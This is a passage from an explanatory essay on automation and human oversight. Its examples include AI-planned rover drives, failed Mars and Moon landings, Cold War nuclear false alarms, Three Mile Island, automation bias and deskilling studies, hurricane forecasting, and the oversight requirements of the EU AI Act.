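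The AI on Earth chose the waypoints, while the rover's own software, ENav, compared possible paths from moment to moment and steered around rocks. JPL's animation of the second drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows the waypoints and these paths separately. If a waypoint had led towards a boulder not visible from orbit, ENav would probably have gone around it, and the drive would still have counted as a success. In a boulder field in 2023, rocks missing from the satellite images lengthened a planned 520 m route to 759 m, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*.

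The AI's route matters most where ENav offers the least protection, such as in soft sand or at a dead end more than 15 m away. The one correction Anthropic describes concerned sand. A better test of the AI would therefore score its routes before the rover drives them, by counting the changes engineers make and asking what would have happened without each one. It would also compare them with routes that human planners draw for the same ground without seeing the AI's version. The two announcements don't report such a comparison.

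Anthropic reported an estimate that the method will halve planning time, though JPL's announcement doesn't include it. Maimone and colleagues say that 25 people, more than half of the rover's robotic operations team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that budget cuts allowed JPL to replace only 40% of them. The smaller team would welcome any time saved, but it also has fewer people who can spot a bad route.

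The two AI-planned drives add up to less than half a kilometre, so they are very little evidence about rare failures. Spirit had driven more than 7 km before it got stuck for good.

The method doesn't seem to have become routine since then. When Perseverance broke Opportunity's distance record in October 2026, reaching 45.22 km, Verma (2026) wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team was still "exploring" generative AI tools to guide AutoNav.

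### Landing with no time to ask

When Perseverance landed in February 2021, a radio signal took about 11 minutes to reach Earth and the descent took about seven. By the time controllers heard that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it had been on the ground for about four minutes.

The Perseverance rover landed in Mars's rocky Jezero Crater with the help of terrain-relative navigation. During the parachute descent, a camera photographed the ground, and software matched the pictures to an onboard map made from orbital images. This reduced the uncertainty in the craft's position from as much as about 3 km to about 40 m. The software then chose the safest spot the craft could still reach, using hazard ratings that people had already assigned across the map. Nobody could know in advance where the craft would be when that choice had to be made. Without this system, NASA would have considered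 the crater too dangerous for a landing.

Other landers have been lost because their software relied on a wrong estimate. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. According to the agency's inquiry, its parachute opened normally, but the lander then swung faster than engineers had expected and reached the limit of what its rotation sensor could measure. For about a second, the software treated the sensor's maximum reading as the true rate of rotation. It calculated an orientation that was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

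The lander's radar measured the distance to the ground along its own beam. To turn this into a height, the software used

altitude = radar distance × cos(angle from vertical)

With the correct angle of 10 degrees, a radar distance of 3,700 m gives an altitude of about 3,640 m. With an incorrect angle of 165 degrees, it gives about −3,570 m. These numbers are illustrative, but the real calculation went wrong in the same way. A negative altitude implied the lander was below the ground, so the software released the parachute, fired the engines for only three seconds and switched to the program for operating on the surface. Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 km up and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

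Engineers had wrongly assumed that the rotation sensor would not stay saturated long enough to matter. The inquiry noted that the onboard software did not check whether the calculated altitude was plausible, and that a rule rejecting negative altitudes would have caught the error. But the lander would still have been descending, so it also needed another way to estimate its altitude. It could have assumed it was hanging upright, since a lander under a parachute does so roughly once the first swings die down. Even with a 20-degree swing, this would have overstated the altitude by only about 6%, which would probably have been accurate enough to keep the parachute attached until a more sensible height.

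In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lander on the Moon in nearly the opposite way. As the craft approached its landing site, it passed over the rim of a crater and the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km. The altimeter correctly reported a sudden increase in height. The software had a rule for ignoring a broken altimeter, which in simplified form was

reject the reading if |measured altitude − estimated altitude| > limit

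The lander rejected the correct altitude reading and continued with its own estimate. When that estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

The rule treated a large disagreement between the altimeter and the estimate as an altimeter fault. It could not tell a bad sensor from a bad estimate, so once the estimate was badly wrong, it would keep rejecting the readings that could have corrected it. One remedy is to start using the altimeter again if its readings agree with one another for several seconds and change at the rate expected from the lander's speed. The jump could also have been predicted from a map of the ground along the route.

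The simplest check before launch, a simulated landing over the actual crater rim, would probably have exposed the fault. ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review, and it acknowledged that its simulations had not properly covered the terrain on the new approach. Changing the site was much like upgrading the physics-based model that supplies an AI weather model, because in both cases the same software has to work in new conditions.

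Better judgement can't replace missing data, however. ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025, and the company blamed a fault in the laser instrument, which was too late in providing usable measurements of the distance to the surface.

Safe mode would not have saved any of these landers, because they would have kept falling while they waited. During a descent, the fallback has to be another way to land, or a way to climb away if the craft has the fuel, and engineers have to load and test it before the descent begins.

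## Nuclear warning and launch decisions

Missile-warning computers have made errors as absurd as the negative altitude that led to Schiaparelli's crash. On 3 June 1980, a US warning display showed 220 Soviet missiles as having already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Unlike the lander, the US system left the irreversible decision to people, who had a few minutes to check other evidence.

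### From detection to launch

A government that fears a missile attack has to detect the missiles, assess whether the signs are real, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The table shows who or what did each job late in the Cold War. The American column is based on *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, and the Soviet column is based on *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025).

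| Link | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Satellites sense the heat of rocket engines, then radars track the missiles | Radars and satellites |
| Assess | Computers count the missiles and send the numbers to four command posts, whose officers confer | A computer grades the alarm, for example as "a massive launch", and officers at several levels add their judgement |
| Decide | The president, in a conference call with senior officials | Probably the top political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff together |
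| Carry out | Military crews, on orders | Military crews, after a preliminary command and then a launch order |

By the early 1980s, machines therefore did nearly all the detecting and much of the assessing, while people kept the last two jobs. Less is publicly known about how much machines do today.

A person in the chain doesn't always have much to decide, though. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, a task that could have been automated with an electrical relay. The alert could be reversed, and Hart and Goldwater defended it because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape an attack.

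In peacetime, the Soviet equipment physically could not pass on a launch order. A preliminary command connected it, but the General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone gave the launch order.

### Why an alarm is usually false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Then

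chance that an alarm is true = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. In a million days there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that the alarm is true |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| A crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand | About 50% |
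| Two independent systems both raise the alarm | About 50% |
| Two systems both raise it, but a tenth of each one's false alarms have a shared cause | About 1% |

A second system helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. The crisis row is more worrying, because nobody can measure the daily chance of attack. That estimate is a political judgement, and changing it can move the answer from "almost certainly false" to "as likely as not" without any new evidence from the sensors.

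The real system raised more alarms than the example assumes. In 1979, American officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. If the daily chance of attack was one in a million, each of those 78 detections had roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of being an attack. Officers escalated only four events to the next level in the 18 months to June 1980. On the same assumption, each of those had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being an attack.

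A neural network would have no real attacks to train on, so developers would have to use simulations and exercises. If half of those contained an attack, the network would learn to treat attacks as common, and would give the alarm in the example a 99.9% chance of being real instead of 0.1%. To correct for this, developers would need to know the true daily chance of attack, which they don't.

An opponent may also try to deceive a warning system, a problem weather forecasters don't face. The opponent could imitate an attack to see how the other side reacts, or hide a real attack behind what looks like a malfunction. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the false data of June 1980 well could have coped with a real attack that began the same way.

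The cost-loss rule, which helps a county decide whether to evacuate before a storm, can also be applied to a nuclear launch. Unlike an evacuation, which saves people from the storm, a launch doesn't stop the incoming missiles. It only uses a country's own missiles before the enemy can destroy them. The avoidable loss L is therefore the value of those missiles for retaliation, and the cost C of acting on a false alarm is a nuclear war. If C is larger than L, no probability below certainty justifies launching on warning alone.

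### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analysed the data from all the sensors. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, and the computers automatically passed the warning on to other command centres. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. According to the memos in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers found anomalies within a minute and dismissed the threat in less than six minutes.

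A later posting by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives a less reassuring account that is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. It reports that eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

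Brown wrote that a ban on connecting the test computer without notice had made a recurrence impossible. But NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly what had gone wrong, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

A faulty 46-cent circuit caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit began changing some zeros to twos. On 3 June, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC sent its bomber crews to start their engines.

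NORAD's own display got its data by another route, so it showed nothing unusual, and NORAD had no means of seeing what it was sending to everyone else. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers rejected the warning within minutes:

- the sensors had detected no missiles;
- the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce;
- different command posts were seeing different numbers.

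Even so, the alert lasted more than half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction on Podvig's website, finds that NORAD had declared "all clear" three minutes after the first false reading. Twenty-one minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the discussion to a more serious level, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as a result. The senators accepted that he did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The reconstruction calls that explanation far too generous and suggests the checklists lacked an option like "I don't trust this thing".

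On 6 June, the fault recurred while engineers were running the system as it had been on 3 June to find the cause. A program they had added to catch the error missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and removed the missile numbers from the test message. SAC's duty officer received new instructions to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data under most conditions. All of these changes were easy to make and could have been in place before the alarms.

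Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, later testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the repairs hadn't ended false warnings.

Direct sensor data exposed the errors of 1979 and June 1980 because both arose further down the chain. Checking that data does not help when the sensors have detected something real. In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched missiles in an exercise, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, records that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. They needed the extra tracking to establish this, because the first reading could not have settled it.

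### What Petrov's judgement proves

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer analysing Soviet satellite data reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's pictures didn't confirm a launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported the alarm as false. Investigators later reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

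Petrov had reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was known to be unreliable. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes high tension at the time over new missiles in Europe, so judging a surprise attack unlikely took some confidence.

Podvig thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, and several higher command centres still had to judge it. At most they would have issued the preliminary command, and no launch order would have followed without explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig still admires Petrov for contradicting a machine that his superiors were proud of.

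The case shows that a person can use knowledge that a program lacks, such as how a war would probably start. It doesn't show that people judge warnings reliably, because every alarm so far has been false, and an officer who dismissed them all without looking would also have been right every time. Nobody knows how often people would recognise a real attack.

In another Soviet incident, in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and staff at all but one recognised it as a mistake. This is a larger sample, but it also shows only that people can refuse a false order.

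Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm could also fail in future. Officers distrust a warning system less as it improves, and an enemy who knows that they expect an attack to involve hundreds of missiles might begin with five.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West, was a way to retaliate after an attack had killed the leadership. It used special missiles that would transmit the launch order to missile silos while in flight, bypassing the levels of command in between.

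A reserve command post could start this process only if the leadership had already given the preliminary command, sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions, and the reserve post had established that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

It is unknown how much freedom the people in that post had. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a mode of Perimeter that could have launched automatically once all the conditions were met. They would have switched it on in a crisis and told the enemy. Podvig reports that, according to Soviet documents, the idea didn't get enough support from the leadership and the system never operated that way, so someone would still have had to assess the situation. That person might have been an officer in a bunker with very little information and no contact with the government. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy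 about a system with so much automation and so few people. Outsiders can't verify what form Perimeter takes now.

### The case for more automation

Supporters of more automation argue mainly that leaders have too little time to decide. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and a submarine-launched missile can arrive much sooner and destroy the command posts first. According to a memoir by former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, a president has three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In 2019, two American defence analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system with response decisions set in advance, because faster weapons were shortening that time further.

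Their argument is about deterrence. If an enemy knows that killing the leaders won't prevent retaliation, it has less reason to try. Assured retaliation could also make leaders more patient, since they wouldn't have to launch before they were sure they were under attack.

The best reply is that a country can get the same patience by making its weapons and communications harder to destroy. The Soviet Union planned on that basis, assuming in one document that only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still hit 80 targets in the United States. Submarines at sea serve the same purpose. These measures cost more than software, but a false alarm doesn't set them off.

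In June 1980, people had the evidence they needed within minutes but failed to act on it for the next half hour, so time was again not the main problem. A simple program that compared NORAD's numbers with the sensor data could have helped. That is a good reason to automate checks on an alarm, but not to automate the launch itself.

Russia's written nuclear doctrine has moved towards faster decisions. The 2020 version allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and doubts that Russia's basic procedures have changed.

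### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in making a similar statement that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states, and none of the statements is a treaty with inspections.

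The US defence act of December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy doesn't list which uses of AI are forbidden.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It isn't binding.

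All the nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained on the UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists the United States and Russia among the opponents. In April 2026, the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* still described the resolution as limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

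The United States promised human control over nuclear weapons in a statement with China but voted against a resolution demanding it. One relevant difference is that the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the resolution covers the whole system that leads up to that decision and carries it out.

### What "human control" leaves open

A president who sees only a machine's conclusion still formally makes the decision. Antony Blinken said as US secretary of state that AI should not be "in the loop" on nuclear use, but leaders have depended on computers to tell them about an attack for half a century. In June 1980, officers could at least compare NORAD's numbers with those from the sensors. If an AI system had instead written a persuasive summary of the situation, a call to NORAD might not have resolved the question of whether the attack was real, because NORAD might not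 have known how the system reached its conclusion. Automation bias would have made the summary even harder to reject.

None of the promises specifies how much a person must be able to see, for how long, or whether approval in advance counts. An officer in Perimeter's bunker who had to launch once certain lights came on would be a human in the loop, and so was SAC's duty officer when his instructions left him nothing to decide.

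A government could strengthen its promise by guaranteeing everyone advising the leader access to sensor data that hasn't passed through the AI system. It could require two people outside the warning command to approve any change to the system's alarm thresholds or to the probability of attack it assumes. It could also state what happens if nobody answers in time, and in that case no weapon ought to be launched.

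## People as supervisors: attention, skill and responsibility

People who promise that a human will stay in control of a machine assume that this person can notice and correct its mistakes. Bainbridge (1983) explains in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, why this gets harder as the machine does more of the work.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation also removes the routine work that used to keep operators good at both.

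A skilled operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. The skill fades without use, so an operator who has watched a machine for years may perform like a beginner after taking over. When the operator takes over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the job needs more skill than usual.

The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to take over within seconds doesn't have time to.

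Citing experiments on attention, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can detect abnormal readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write readings in a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the computer decides faster and uses more measurements than a person could, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

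The first operators of an automated plant have usually run it by hand, experience that their successors will lack. Weather services may have the same problem once they employ forecasters who have never worked without AI guidance. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge still wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, where a failure develops within seconds, as in some reactor faults. She argues against building the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

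### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. Less than three minutes later, the operators sharply reduced the flow. Their instruments showed the water level in the pressuriser rising, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure can surge. But the level was rising because water was boiling elsewhere in the system and pushing more water up towards the open valve. The water level in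 the reactor eventually fell below the top of the core, and about half the fuel melted.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. That is a good argument for more automation. The plant measured the pressure and temperature of its cooling water, so a simple program could have calculated

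margin to boiling = boiling point at the current pressure − water temperature

At 15 megapascals, close to the reactor's normal pressure, water at 305 °C is about 37 degrees below boiling, but at 9 megapascals it boils. A program could have kept the pumps running at full flow until the water was safely below boiling again. Permanently locking the pumps at full flow would be worse, because in some other accidents too much cold water at high pressure can damage the reactor vessel.

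The accident is also a good argument for better displays. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. No instrument showed the water level in the core, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. After more than two hours, a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing a backup valve, which stopped the leak. An interlock on the pumps would have protected the core, but people would still have needed to find the leak.

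The operators also could not have practised for this combination of falling pressure and rising water level on their training simulator, which could not reproduce it. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, wrote a warning about the incident, but it never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

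### Measured effects on attention and skill

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem that the machine didn't signal, or to follow bad advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. All the students had gauges showing what they needed to know, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to signal an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without it. Trained operators might do better, but they also have to stay alert for years rather than for one session.

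Some of the most direct measurements of skill loss come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Once the centres had the software, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on.

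The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a longer trend, the season or a different mix of patients might explain some of the fall. The later patients were somewhat younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They found almost no change in the number of advanced adenomas, but these were too rare for the researchers to conclude much about them.

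A newer trial in Norway didn't find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
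|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once people work without the software again. If so, the most dangerous time would be just after a machine fails. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest lasting loss.

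The Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI. A forecaster who sees AI guidance on every shift never practises without it, so the effect on their skill could be larger.

### When a person and a machine do worse together

Adding a human reviewer often lowers accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

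On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments shows how this happens. A person who has the final say over the AI's answers can correct some and spoil others, so

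accuracy together = AI's accuracy + share corrected − share spoiled

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Corrected minus spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. The average result of those three was positive but very uncertain.

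The experiments varied a lot, and many used students or online workers. They also measured average performance, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the worst errors, but an organisation that keeps a reviewer for that reason should check that the reviewer does stop them.

### What the hurricane forecaster adds

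The National Hurricane Center (NHC) tested AI models before using them in decisions, then treated the 2025 season as a trial in live forecasting. Cangialosi and colleagues note that output from some of the models did not always arrive in time that year. Some of the NHC's consensus aids now include DeepMind's model, but a specialist still issues the official forecast every six hours. Forecasters at Germany's weather service have compared its AI model with physics-based models in daily work since September 2025, and *AICON* (2026) calls such evaluation essential before full deployment.

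Specialists may add little to Atlantic track forecasts. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts were about as skilful as the best automatic consensus aids, and DeepMind's model has slightly beaten the official forecasts at some lead times. If that lead holds up, the hotel-review result suggests that people's adjustments could make the model's track forecasts worse.

The evidence for human specialists is stronger for intensity. In 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts predicted rapid intensification better than the models did. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, said in a public-radio story republished by KJZZ that DeepMind led on track for Hurricane Isaias in 2026 but did worse on intensity than the center's blended forecast. That blend is partly automatic, so its accuracy isn't due to human skill alone.

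In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what human forecasters contribute. They took the discussions that NHC forecasters write about each storm and added them to a program that already used 13 measurements of the storm and its surroundings. The average error in 24-hour wind forecasts for storms in 2022 and 2023 fell from 9.89 to 8.90 knots, or about 10%. The text clearly contains useful information, but forecasters write it after seeing many other models, and at least three hours after the time of the program's other data. Some of the gain may therefore come from those models or from newer observations rather than from the forecasters' judgement.

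Brennan also values continuity, because models can change drastically from one update to the next. But continuity delays the response to real changes. Suppose a forecaster always moves the official track halfway towards the model's latest position. If the model jumps 200 km by mistake and then returns, the official track moves only 100 km before it starts to come back. But if the storm really has changed course, the official track is 100 km behind at the first update and still 50 km behind six hours later. Dan Brown, who runs the NHC's forecast operations, told AFP in a report published by The Straits Times that AI models seem good at quickly predicting shifts in complex steering patterns. Too much continuity would do harm in those cases. A program could also smooth the track, so continuity alone doesn't require a person.

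Track error measures only part of a hurricane forecaster's job. Forecasters also work out where water and wind will endanger people, and explain those dangers. Even with a perfect track forecast, county officials would still need to know which streets will flood. In the National Weather Service interview, Wallace Hogsett describes hurricane forecasting as communicating a range of possibilities and their risks. It's plausible that people do this better than a program, but track scores can't show whether they do. The NHC could test it separately, for example by asking emergency managers what they understood from a warning and whether it reached them early enough to act.

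If the automatic track forecast remains more accurate than the one specialists adjust, it would make sense for them to spend less time adjusting it and more time on intensity, hazards and calls with local officials. They would still need some practice forecasting the track themselves, for days when the models fail.

### One crew for several reactors

A small reactor in a remote place earns too little to pay for a large staff, so Purdue's engineers hope that one crew in a distant control room will eventually monitor several reactors. Whether a crew can do this safely depends largely on how often two reactors need attention at the same time.

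Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reactor raises an alarm every 200 hours on average, that alarms are independent, and that each occupies the crew for 30 minutes.

| Reactors per crew | Alarms a year | Alarms during which another reactor raises one | Overlaps a year | Eight-hour shifts with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | None | 0 | 96% |
| 10 | 438 | 2% | About 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 2,190 | 12% | About 250 | 14% |

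A crew supervising five reactors has about 25 times as many overlapping events as a crew supervising one. But the crew with one reactor gets almost no practice and spends most shifts watching nothing happen. Supervising several could keep people more alert and better practised, up to a point.

The table is optimistic because a storm, a failed data link or a bad software update could affect many reactors together. Each reactor should therefore be able to stay safe alone for at least

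time to notice + time to finish another alarm + time to understand this reactor + time to act

If these take 2, 30, 15 and 5 minutes, the total is 52 minutes. A reactor that needs human help sooner than that should have its own crew or a reliable automatic response. The company should also use a simulator to measure how long a crew takes to understand a fault that begins while they are busy with a different reactor.

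*Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) describes the work of Lauren Fortier, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used to supervise reactor operations on an aircraft carrier. She is designing a control system that people and computers can share. It begins by guiding operators through steps they would take anyway, and autonomy is added gradually. The program follows explicit rules of the form "if this happens, do that", so an operator who takes over can see which step it has reached. Fortier isn't using machine learning, because engineers don't yet have the tools to validate it for this job.

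### A working arrangement for supervisors

For a sample of cases, supervisors should write down their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. This gives them practice and shows whether their judgement adds anything to the machine's. Doing it for every case would take too long, and it makes no sense in an emergency.

Bainbridge suggests that operators practise by taking manual control for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator where that isn't practical. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so exercises should teach general ways of finding a problem as well as fixed responses. A forecast office could hide the AI guidance from one forecaster on randomly chosen days while a colleague issues the real forecast.

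Small losses of skill are hard to detect by counting successes. A tester needs about 800 cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28% to 22%. A plant that runs 20 exercises a year would learn more by measuring how long crews take to find each fault.

**Supervisors need time and authority to refuse.** Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. The schedule should therefore include time for checking. Refusing the machine's advice should take no more effort than accepting it, and supervisors can explain a refusal afterwards. The organisation also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers in time, which should usually be to take the safest available action.

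**Measure whether overrides help.** Forecasters can do this easily because they can score the machine's rejected forecast against the real storm. Suppose that in a year they change the machine's track 200 times. They improve it 90 times, by 40 km on average, and make it worse 110 times, by 25 km on average. The average gain is

(90 × 40 − 110 × 25) / 200 = 4.25 km

Forecasters' overrides help slightly overall, even though most of them do harm. Separate results for each type of storm would show when forecasters should change the predicted track. Engineers at a plant can't observe what a rejected command would have done, so they would have to replay the case in a simulator.

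A high rate of refusals isn't always a sign of good supervision. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there. The operators may have distrusted the machine or wanted to keep their skills, and managers would need to ask them to find out.

### Who answers for an error

After an accident, the last person who could have stopped it may get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) gives that name to people who are blamed for the failure of a system over which they had little control. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the Kemeny commission found that the operators had made mistakes but also criticised their training, their control room, the companies involved and the regulator.

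A fairer rule is to hold each party responsible for what it could have known and changed.

| Party | What it should answer for |
|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, tests, known faults, and warning users about new ones |
| Organisation using the machine | The decision to use it, its limits, the fallback, staffing and training |
| Supervisor on duty | Reasonable use of the information and time available |
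| Regulator | The conditions it set and whether it checked them |

If a developer knows that its model fails in certain storms and doesn't tell the weather service, the developer should be responsible for the result. If it warns the service and the service uses the model for those storms anyway, the responsibility moves to the service. A supervisor who has ten seconds to approve an action and no independent information should bear very little responsibility.

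International conventions generally make a nuclear plant's operating company liable for accidents even if it did nothing wrong. Victims then know whom to claim from, but a software supplier may have less reason to be careful, so the operating company should require the supplier by contract to test its software and report faults. In the United States, people harmed by a bad public forecast may have no claim. Families of lobster fishermen who died in a 1980 storm off Massachusetts sued the government over a forecast made while a weather buoy was broken. They won at trial, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1986. A weather service that adopts an AI model will therefore answer for it mostly through public criticism and political oversight.

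### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. They must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
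- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

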